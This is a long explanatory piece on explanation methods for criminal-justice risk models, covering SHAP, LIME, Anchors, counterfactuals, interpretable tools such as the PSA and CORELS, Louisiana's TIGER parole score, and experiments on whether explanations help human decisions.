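A SHAP list explains why this person scored higher than a particular comparison group. A long criminal record stands out among everyone arrested in a county, but not among prisoners applying for parole. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warns that the choice of comparison distribution changes attributions "not just in quantity, but also in quality". *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) calls the usual choice of comparison group "arbitrary" and argues that readers need access to it to interpret the values.

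The model relies heavily on the defendant's record. With a short record, his prediction would be 0.40 instead of 0.90. A judge who sees only "age 0.19, record 0.09" could easily conclude that the score hardly reflects his record, and so count the record twice by giving it extra weight when deciding.

The order of the list may also matter. Some judges regard youth as a reason for leniency and a long record as a reason for severity, so one list could make them more lenient and the other more severe. With a label such as "compared with people arrested in this county last year", the judge would at least know what the shares mean, but would still not learn the more useful fact that the prediction is so high because the defendant has both traits.

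### LIME: a simple formula that fits nearby cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating a complex model with a simple one that needs to match it only for records similar to that of the person being scored. Their method, LIME, creates many altered versions of the person's record and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to versions that resemble the original, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

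Let f be the model, g the simple formula, x the person and z an altered version. LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² ).

The squared term measures how far the simple formula's output is from the model's. The factor π(z) shrinks as the distance D from the real person grows, and σ sets how quickly. Ω penalises complexity, usually by capping the number of inputs in the explanation.

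Real uses of LIME involve thousands of random alterations, but the invented defendant has only four possible versions, including himself. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum is

g = 0.15 + 0.30 × young + 0.40 × long record.

For the defendant, this gives 0.85, slightly below the model's 0.90. A weighted sum can't reproduce the extra risk that the model assigns to the combination of youth and a long record, so the fit spreads the error over all four versions. If each changed trait halves a version's weight in the fit, the estimate for the defendant rises to about 0.88, and the weights on the two traits rise to 0.33 and 0.43. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the trait weights approach 0.40 and 0.50, the drops in the model's prediction when the defendant loses one trait and keeps the other.

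The explanation therefore depends on σ, which has no obviously correct value. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's settings as heuristic and note that its formula may not match the model's output even for the person it is meant to explain, as happens above. They also found a weighting that makes the same kind of regression produce Shapley values. This version, KernelSHAP, is a common way to estimate SHAP values for any type of model.

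Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is highly nonlinear even near the person's inputs. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the model's scores for the altered versions and showing the result to the user. A judge could use this measure to see when the listed weights are a poor guide to the score.

### Anchors: rules that are enough to fix the prediction

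The weights from LIME do not tell a reader which other people they apply to. To deal with this, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the weights with an if-then rule built from the person's own traits. A rule A that the person x satisfies counts as an anchor if

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A ) ≥ 0.95,

where z is a randomly drawn person and 0.95 is the threshold that the researchers used. The search begins with an empty rule. In each round, it tries adding each of the person's traits and keeps the most precise candidate, until it is confident that the rule meets the threshold. If several rules qualify, the best is the one with the widest coverage, meaning the largest share of people who satisfy it.

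Anchors explain a category, so the invented model needs a cut-off. Suppose it labels anyone at 0.60 or above as high risk, which applies only to people who are young and have long records. In the original reference group, half of young people have long records, so the rule "young" has a precision of 50%, as does the rule "long record". The anchor therefore has to include both traits, and it covers a quarter of the group.

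The choice of group affects anchors too. If 96% of the group had long records, 96% of young people would be labelled high risk, and "young" by itself would qualify as an anchor. A judge would then read that youth is enough for a high-risk label, although no young person with a short record gets that label.

Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for a model trained on people released from prison. One rule predicted no new arrest for people who had no earlier offences or prison violations and whose crime was not against property. Another predicted a new arrest for unmarried Black men who had one to five earlier offences and whose crime was not against property. The researchers concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail. A rule like this shows the problem more plainly than a list of weights could, because anyone can see that race is one of its conditions.

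Individually precise rules can still conflict. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), researchers generated anchors for four models on a recidivism dataset. For every model, they found rules that made opposite predictions but could apply to the same person. For boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and were right about 74% of the time on new cases, 333 rules produced 87 such overlaps. For logistic regression, which was right 60% of the time, 196 rules produced 735. Each rule may well be right for 95% of the people it covers, but anyone who satisfies two conflicting rules must be an exception to one of them. A judge who has seen only one of those rules would not know about the conflict.

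### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the result

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand or contest a decision without having to follow the model's internal logic. In their example, a loan applicant learns that they would have been approved with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.

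To find the nearest such change, they search for an altered record x′ that minimises

λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the real record. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance, they suggest adding up the change in each input, divided by how much that input typically varies. This usually leaves most inputs unchanged, so the explanation stays short.

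With the cut-off at 0.60, the invented defendant has two equally near counterfactuals. If he were older, his prediction would be 0.50, and with a short record it would be 0.40. Either change would remove the high-risk label. Unlike SHAP's ranking of his two traits, these counterfactuals don't depend on a reference group, but they do depend on the cut-off. If the agency lowered it to 0.45, only the short record would still remove the label.

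The choice of distance measure also affects the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues explained a model that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student, a distance that ignored the different scales of the inputs produced a counterfactual with an impossible grade average of −1.6. The distance they recommend left the student's average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score from 48 to 32.4.

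A single counterfactual can also hide alternatives. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, developed a method called DiCE that searches for several at once. It minimises

average failure to flip the result + λ₁ × average distance from the person − λ₂ × diversity.

DiCE measures diversity as the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance between two counterfactuals). For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, this is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is zero if they are identical. The defendant's two counterfactuals, "older" and "short record", differ in both traits, so by DiCE's measure d is 1 and the diversity is 0.75. The method therefore favours showing both over showing one of them twice.

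Mothilal and colleagues applied DiCE to a model they had trained on the COMPAS dataset. For one person whom the model would have denied bail, the counterfactuals included being Caucasian and facing a misdemeanour charge instead of a felony. The person could not act on either, but the counterfactual about race gives strong grounds for questioning the model. However, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

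In lending, counterfactuals are often meant as advice, but a defendant cannot change their age or erase a conviction. In court, counterfactuals are more useful for checking records. If one fewer prior arrest would change a defendant's label, the defence knows to verify the arrest count first. Rodríguez could have used a counterfactual to show that the error in his assessment mattered.

### The model's reasons and the causes of crime

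The methods differ in how faithfully they describe a model. A counterfactual is an actual input and output of the model, so anyone with access can confirm it by running the model once. An anchor holds for a known share of cases in the group its designers chose. LIME's formula approximates the model and may fit well or badly. SHAP's shares always add up to the right total, but using another reference group would change both the total and the proportions in which it is divided.

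Even a faithful explanation describes the model, not the causes of crime. The invented model's predictions may be higher for young people because they commit more offences or because police stop them more often, and the shares would be the same in both cases. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. That trust might vanish if the person had another star sign, but this would not show whether Capricorns are honest. Similarly, if having a job lowered a defendant's score, it would not follow that finding jobs for defendants prevents crime.

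Correlation between inputs makes attributions harder to interpret, and age and criminal record are strongly correlated because a long record takes time to build. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP so that a known trait also provides information about the unknown ones, but they allow users to treat the inputs as independent to simplify the calculation. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) compares the two approaches and finds that strong correlation has "a profound effect" on the result.

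Suppose half the prisoners in a prison are older and have long records, and the other half are young and have short ones. A second invented model does not use age and predicts 0.70 for a long record and 0.30 for a short one. An older prisoner's prediction is therefore 0.20 above the average of 0.50. If the calculation treats the inputs as independent, knowing his age leaves the average at 0.50, so age gets no credit and his record gets all 0.20. If it uses the correlation, knowing his age raises the average to 0.70, because older prisoners all have long records. Age and record then get 0.10 each, even though the model does not use age.

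*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats both calculations as correct, but for different questions. Treating inputs as independent suits questions about the model itself, while using their correlation suits questions about the wider system in which the model works. The difference would matter to a court if the example involved race instead of age. The first calculation would correctly show that the model does not use race, but it would hide that criminal record was acting as a stand-in for race. The second would reveal this but wrongly suggest that race was an input.

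Assuming independence can also produce unrealistic inputs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP combines the person's values with other people's, and that LIME changes inputs independently. Either method may therefore run the model on a 19-year-old with 15 earlier prison terms. The training data contain no such person, so the model's output is close to arbitrary, yet it still affects the explanation of a real defendant's score.

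These weaknesses also limit what explanations can prove about bias. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), explanations can be designed to look harmless even when the model discriminates, and post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model is fair.

### How often explanations disagree on real data

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods conflict. One of their four datasets was a version of the COMPAS data with 4,937 defendants and seven inputs, including age, race, earlier offences and length of stay in jail. The researchers trained models to predict whether COMPAS had rated each defendant high or low risk, so the explanations describe imitations of COMPAS rather than COMPAS itself. One input was whether the defendant went on to reoffend,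 which no real tool could know in advance, so the study tests explanation methods and not a usable risk model.

The researchers explained predictions for 1,482 defendants with LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. For each pair of methods, they compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each input raised or lowered the score. They also calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put all the inputs in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. For those defendants, the inputs that mattered most by one method tended to matter least by the other.

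Sampling error in SHAP can't explain this disagreement, because with seven inputs the researchers could calculate exact values from all 128 subsets. The methods agreed more on which inputs belonged in the top five, but any two lists of five from seven inputs must share at least three. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. For neural networks, it was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression. Deployed risk tools typically use few inputs and simple models, so their explanations should conflict less.

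Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had run into disagreements between them. In a separate study, they showed 25 researchers and engineers conflicting explanations of the COMPAS imitation and asked which they would rely on. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition defeats much of the purpose of an explanation, because one that fits the reader's expectations is unlikely to correct them.

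Some of this disagreement is to be expected. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which summarises the results of Krishna and colleagues as median rank correlations below 0.5, argues that many of the methods compute different quantities and so need not agree. For the invented defendant, SHAP gave his traits 0.175 and 0.225, while LIME with equal weights gave them 0.30 and 0.40, and both calculations were correct. The paper recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same reference group and treat unknown inputs alike before concluding that either is unreliable.

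Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, removed those differences by running the same method repeatedly on the same model and person. They used datasets on income, credit and diabetes. Each run drew a new sample of 100 people as the reference group, a size that SHAP's official tutorials often use. In the worst case they examined closely, a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, two runs ranked different inputs first 42.9% of the time. On two smaller datasets, the most common top input ranked first in about 96% of runs. Explanations could change even when the model was very confident in its prediction.

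Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random sample with a few typical profiles. The explanations varied much less from run to run, but on the large credit dataset the top three inputs often differed from those calculated with the full reference group. A stable explanation is therefore not necessarily accurate. Developers of recidivism models with few inputs can avoid most of this problem by calculating SHAP values exactly and fixing the reference group in advance.

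Even with a single explanation method, models that make the same predictions can get different explanations. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that gave the same yes-or-no answers on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation between their SHAP values was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and most conflicts were between types, such as decision trees and logistic regression. Trees can represent traits that reinforce each other, while logistic regression, as a plain weighted sum, has to spread the joint effect over the separate inputs. Thackshanaramana gives the example of a defendant whom both types rate high risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

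Part of the conflict may arise because models can assign the same labels but different probabilities. Suppose an alternative to the first invented model predicts 0.10 for neither trait, 0.50 for youth only, 0.30 for a long record only and 0.90 for both. With a cut-off of 0.60, it labels everyone as the original does. But in the original reference group, SHAP now gives youth 0.275 and the record 0.175, so youth ranks first. If the two models were equally accurate, an agency might choose between them on cost or convenience, and that choice would determine whether the defendant's age or his record appeared as the main reason for his score.

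## Tools that can be read in full: the Public Safety Assessment and rule lists

An agency can avoid choosing between conflicting explanations by using a model that people can read for themselves. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who led the reconstruction of COMPAS's age curve, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that institutions should do this whenever the stakes are high.

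### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or its owner keeps it secret. The kind of explanation Rudin objects to is a second model that imitates the black box. It cannot be a perfect copy, because then an agency could use it in place of the black box. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one defendant in ten, and the judge doesn't know which ones. Even an imitation that makes the same predictions may give the wrong reasons, as Rudin's team argued about the reconstructions of COMPAS. Rudin prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

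This objection applies most directly to approximations such as LIME. Rudin's separate criticism of counterfactuals is that the smallest change that would alter the prediction may not be the easiest one for the person to make. For example, a lender doesn't know whether an applicant would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job. This criticism matters less for defendants, who can rarely act on a counterfactual.

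Rudin also worries about data entry errors. If staff get each item wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, 73% of questionnaires with 130 items will contain at least one mistake, compared with 9% of those with nine items. This comparison is a little unfair to COMPAS, because most of its items do not affect the risk scores. For the 26 items that Rudin's team counted as inputs to the violence score, the figure would be 23%.

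Judges also cannot easily combine a black-box score with facts it leaves out. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often such facts matter. The researchers analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and searched for all the small decision trees that predicted each magistrate's decisions well. Depending on the magistrate, every one of those trees was wrong in 2% to 33% of cases. They read the records for a sample of these cases and traced every case in the sample to data errors, charges outside the county or details missing from the data. Rudin is a co-author, and the paper repeats the view that courts should avoid black boxes.

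Rudin rejects the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better, for data that consist of a few meaningful facts, as criminal records do. Many different models will usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and Rudin suspects that they will often include a simple one. This is a conjecture about data in general, so researchers still have to look for a simple model in each case.

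Finding an accurate interpretable model can take more expertise and computing time than training a black box, and companies have little to gain from a rule that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests a law against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

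### Scoring a defendant with the PSA

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a readable tool that many American courts already use. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers chose its nine factors after analysing 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. The foundation called one predicted outcome "new criminal activity". Newer documents use the term "new criminal arrest", which is closer to what the data record.

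The tool has separate scales for a new arrest, a missed court date and a new violent arrest before trial. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which helps courts use the tool. There are eleven rows for nine factors because two rows combine other factors.

| Factor | New arrest | Missed court date | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
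| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 | – | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at time of arrest | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier conviction of either kind | – | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
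| Missed court dates in past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more | 2 for one, 4 for more | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 | – | – |

Staff convert the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6:

| Score | Points for new arrest | Points for missed court date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3–4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5–6 | 3–4 |
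| 5 | 7–8 | 5–6 |
| 6 | 9–13 | 7 |

For a new violent arrest, the report shows only a warning flag, which appears at four points or more.

Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has one misdemeanour conviction, plus a pending charge and a missed court date, both from last year. He has no felony or violent convictions and has never been sentenced to jail or prison. On the new-arrest scale, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. The total is 7, which gives him a score of 5. On the missed-court scale, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. The total is 4, which gives him a score of 4. On the violence scale, he gets 2 points and no flag.

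Unlike SHAP values, these points do not depend on a reference group, so a pending charge adds three points to anyone's new-arrest total. If the man missed court because he was in hospital, the judge can subtract the points for the missed date and see that his new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 4 and his failure-to-appear score from 4 to 3. Converting point totals to scores hides some differences. If his earlier conviction had been for a violent offence, his new-arrest total would be 8, but his score would still be 5.

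Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts from calculating official scores by hand, to prevent arithmetic errors, and requires software instead. It also requires each report to list the person's result on every factor, so a defence lawyer can compare the entries with the record and redo the sum.

The published tables do not include the probability of arrest at each score or a recommendation for what to do with the person. Each court system sets its own recommendations in a Release Conditions Matrix, which Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* describes as a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release. One county might respond to the shoplifting defendant's scores with reminders of his court dates, and another with regular supervision. The *PSA Scoring App* calculates the scores, matches them to the local conditions,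 and prepares the report. The recommendation reflects how much risk local officials will accept, though a judge could easily assume that it comes from the 1.5 million cases, as the scores do. The judge makes the final decision and can depart from the recommendation.

### A rule list and the proof that it is the best

A rule list is another kind of readable model. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, developed an algorithm called CORELS that finds such lists. They applied it to 6,907 of the Broward County defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data, with this typical result:

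1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The researchers ran CORELS ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the defendants each time. Seven runs produced these rules, sometimes in another order, and three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25. (An example at the start of the paper, which Rudin also reproduces, has 21 to 23 in the second rule.)

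For the shoplifting defendant, the prediction depends on whether his pending charge counts as an earlier offence. If it does, he has two earlier offences and the second rule predicts a new charge. Otherwise he has one, and the list predicts no new charge. Even with a model this short, readers need to know how its designers defined the inputs.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

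Angelino and her co-authors set λ to 0.005 here, so an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be included, which means about 31 fewer errors in a training set of 6,217 people.

CORELS could choose from about 122 conditions, which can form 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 211 million of four. To avoid checking them all, it builds lists from the top and can discard all lists that start with the same rules at once. Each person gets the prediction of the first rule that applies, so later rules can't correct the mistakes of earlier ones. The mistakes and rule penalties so far therefore add up to a minimum total for every list that starts the same way.

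Suppose the best complete list found so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of people. Its total is 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34%, that list's total can't be lower than 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, so CORELS can skip every list that begins with those two rules.

Other proofs narrow the search further. For instance, a rule that decides the prediction for fewer than 0.5% of people can't belong to the best list, because deleting it would lower the penalty by more than it could raise the error rate. Once CORELS has checked or excluded every candidate, the best list it has found must be the best possible. Rudin reports that the search took less than a minute on the Broward data.

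The guarantee holds only for lists made from those conditions, for the people in the training data, and for an objective that counts both kinds of mistake equally. A different kind of model might do better, and a different list might work better on new defendants.

### Accuracy, and what happens when a model moves

The CORELS lists were right for 66.5% of the defendants left out of training, and COMPAS was right for 66.0%. That is effectively a tie, since both figures varied by nearly two percentage points between test groups. CORELS also had the advantage of being trained on people from the same county. Like COMPAS, the lists had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. None of the lists used race, even when the researchers made it available.

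*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020), which Rudin also co-authored, compared more methods on more outcomes. It used records of 1,954 people in Broward County and about 250,000 in Kentucky to predict six categories of reoffending over six months and two years. The best interpretable model's AUC was always within 0.026 of the best black box's, and the difference was 0.007 to 0.009 for two-year outcomes in Kentucky.

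However, Wang and her co-authors counted some fairly long models as interpretable. One of the better models in Kentucky adds up 28 thresholds on 14 factors. A reader can follow it on a set of charts, but it would be tedious to calculate by hand. An algorithm called RiskSLIM produced much shorter points tables, which did somewhat worse than the other interpretable models in Kentucky. For predicting any reoffending within two years, RiskSLIM's AUC was 0.003 below the PSA's, while the other interpretable models all had higher AUCs than the PSA. The results therefore support Rudin's claim, but a model short enough to fit on a card may be slightly less accurate than a longer interpretable model.

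RiskSLIM produced different tables for the two places. The Broward table gives one point for being 31 or younger, one for at least four earlier misdemeanour charges and one for any charge in the last three years. The Kentucky table ignores age. It gives one point for at least two earlier arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five, counting only arrests that led to a conviction. Both use the same formula:

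probability of reoffending = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − points)).

This gives an estimated risk of 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three. The shoplifting defendant has two points in Broward, for a risk of 50%, and none in Kentucky, for a risk of 12%. The two tables also predict different outcomes. In Broward, reoffending meant any new charge, and 45.5% of people had one within two years. In Kentucky, it meant a charge that led to a conviction, and 20.4% of people had one.

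Wang and her co-authors also tested models trained in one place on people from the other. In predicting two-year reoffending in Broward, black-box models trained in Kentucky had AUCs 0.035 to 0.060 lower than those trained in Broward. When models trained in Broward were tested in Kentucky, the AUC was 0.051 to 0.086 lower for black-box models and 0.046 to 0.120 lower for interpretable ones. The different definitions of reoffending may account for some of this. The places also differed in the age at which reoffending was most common, which was between 18 and 29 in Broward but in the early to mid-thirties in Kentucky.

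These losses are several times larger than the differences between interpretable models and black boxes. An agency would probably improve its predictions more by using local data than by using a more complex model. With a points table, its staff can also see that an imported tool adds a point for being 31 or younger, and ask whether that makes sense for their population.

### Whether readers catch more mistakes

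Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

The model was a weighted sum of two factors (number of bathrooms and floor area) for some participants and eight for others. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction, so that differences in behaviour would come from how they presented the model.

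In the first experiment, 1,250 people either worked without a model or used one of the four versions. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-factor model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-factor black box, even though copying the model would have given participants better estimates, on average, for ordinary apartments.

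The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national average, gave the same result.

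The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference among participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Courts could try asking judges for a provisional view before they see the score, or flagging unusual cases.

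Judges have more training than online participants and more reason to be careful, so the effect may be weaker in court. The experiments also do not test Rudin's main comparison, because the participants with a black box saw no explanation of it. But they show that people can understand a model and still not notice when it goes wrong. A judge who knows how many points a missed court date adds could still overlook that the defendant missed it because of a hospital stay.

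The researchers themselves used the weights to work out which apartments the model would misprice. An auditor or defence expert could look for flaws in a risk tool the same way, but judges with a few minutes for each case are less likely to have time.

### A score that prisoners cannot change

Knowing the reasons for a score may also do little to help the person being scored. In 2025, ProPublica and Verite News reported on TIGER, a risk score used in Louisiana's prisons. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) had developed it about a decade earlier to identify prisoners who needed services such as addiction counselling. It became one factor in parole decisions in 2018, and at that stage it could help a prisoner. According to LSU, Theortric Givens left prison after 44 years partly because of a low score.

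Since August 2024, a state law has allowed only prisoners with a low-risk score to go before the parole board. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high score, though some of them would not have been eligible for parole anyway. Experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to exclude so many prisoners automatically.

Most of the factors in TIGER concern a prisoner's past, such as the crimes committed, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations. None reflects efforts at rehabilitation in prison. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old serving 20 years for drug offences, had taken anger management classes, enrolled in drug treatment and learned a trade. Two months before his parole hearing, officials wrote to him that his moderate score made him ineligible. He had violated an earlier parole by drinking and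 staying out after curfew, and such violations weigh heavily in the score.

Alexander told the reporters that prisoners had no idea how the scores worked. A published points table would solve that problem, and he could use it to check for errors in his record. If the record was correct, the table would only show him which past events counted toward his score, and he could not change those. A counterfactual explanation, such as that he might have qualified if he had kept to his curfew decades ago, would also describe something he could not change.

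Defendants also can't change most of the facts in the PSA by the time of the hearing, but the judge can listen to the defendant and set the score aside. Manchanda and colleagues call this kind of safeguard "recourse" and argue that people must remain available to correct wrong data and consider unusual circumstances.

Louisiana's parole board could do this before the law changed. In 2021, it considered parole for Alonzo Allen, who had the same score as Alexander and a similar criminal history. A warden praised his efforts to overcome addiction, and a board member asked whether the score might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he had a steady job and had not violated his parole.

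One successful release does not show that the board predicts better than the score. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the five-year rate of return to custody at about 23% for people the board paroled and nearly twice that for all released prisoners. The board credits its careful reviews for the difference. But many of the people it chose may have been low-risk by any measure, so the comparison cannot show how much the board's judgement added to the score.

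The law may also face a constitutional challenge. The US Constitution forbids states from increasing a punishment retroactively, and courts have traditionally treated the chance of parole as part of a sentence. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told the reporters that Louisiana appears to have increased punishments retroactively by tying parole to a score that good behaviour cannot lower.

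## Alufaisan and colleagues: adding a rule-based explanation to a prediction

The apartment-price experiments compared a readable model with an unexplained black box. A court with a complex model would more likely attach a post-hoc explanation to each prediction. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict recidivism. They ran all three conditions needed to isolate the effect of an explanation.

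### The task

The researchers recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and divided them into six groups of 50. Three groups predicted whether defendants in the COMPAS data had reoffended within two years. The other three predicted whether people in American census records had a high income. For each task, one group saw only a description of the person, one also saw a model's prediction, and one saw the description, the prediction and an anchor, which is an if-then rule whose conditions nearly guarantee the model's prediction. In an invented example, the screen might show the prediction "will reoffend" and the rule "under 25 with more than three earlier offences".

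For the recidivism task, the researchers trained their own model instead of using COMPAS's predictions. Its inputs were gender, age, race, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge and, apparently, the COMPAS risk score. If the descriptions also included that score, even the group without a prediction had some help.

Each participant did 10 practice cases and then 50 that counted, drawn at random so that each of the two answers was right half the time. After every answer, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and learned whether they had been right. The model was right on 69% of the recidivism cases that participants saw and 84% of the income cases.

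Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results about whether explanations help. In two that found a benefit, people made a simple choice between two answers, about the fat content of meals in photographs or about whether hotel reviews were fake. Several that found no benefit used tables of facts about people or houses, and participants often gave a number or could revise their first answer. Alufaisan and her co-authors combined tables of facts with a simple choice to see whether the form of the answer explained the conflicting results.

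### Accuracy in the six groups

The paper plots the group averages but prints only one of them, 63.7% for people who judged defendants without a prediction. That is close to what Dressel and Farid had found. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give figures for the rest:

| | No prediction | Prediction only | Prediction and anchor | Model alone |
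|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% | 69.2% |
| Income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 83.9% |

On income, predictions clearly helped. The anchor group did better still, but its lead over the prediction-only group was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). If anchors made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 28% of the time. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they could easily have credited explanations with the whole nine-point gain, even though six of those points came with the prediction alone.

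On recidivism, none of the three groups differed significantly from the others, so the paper's general conclusion that predictions improve human decisions rests on the income task. One likely reason the recidivism groups didn't differ is that participants who copied the model every time would have gained only about five points over people working alone, compared with about 20 points on income.

The 60.0% in the table calls for some caution. In their meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues calculate that the anchor group did worse than the prediction-only group by 0.55 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.95). But the original paper reports p-values above 0.75 for every comparison between the recidivism groups, and a gap of nearly four points should have produced a much lower p-value. Schemmer and colleagues assume that scores varied less than the original paper reports for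 the unaided group, but that alone doesn't explain the mismatch. At least one of the published figures is probably wrong, so this experiment is weak evidence that anchors reduce accuracy.

### Who beat the model

Of the 200 participants who saw predictions, 14 were more accurate than the model on the same 50 cases. One was in the income task and 13 were in the recidivism task, where 10 had seen the prediction alone and three had seen it with the anchor. Alufaisan and her co-authors had expected more people to outperform the model with explanations than without them.

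The comparison involves only 13 people, too few to conclude that anchors stopped people from catching the model's mistakes. If anchors had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would still occur about 7% of the time. Alufaisan and colleagues also test several other hypotheses, which makes it more likely that at least one result would look unusual by chance.

Luck also plays a large part in who beats the model. Over 50 cases, someone whose true accuracy is 64% will typically score six or seven points above or below that. The model's accuracy also varied between participants, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, because each saw a different set of cases. Some of the 13 may have beaten the model only because they scored above their true accuracy or saw cases on which the model did poorly.

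### Reliance, confidence and time

Participants agreed with the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, particularly in the income task. The researchers take this as a sign that people could partly recognise bad predictions. Anchors did not significantly change how often participants agreed with the model.

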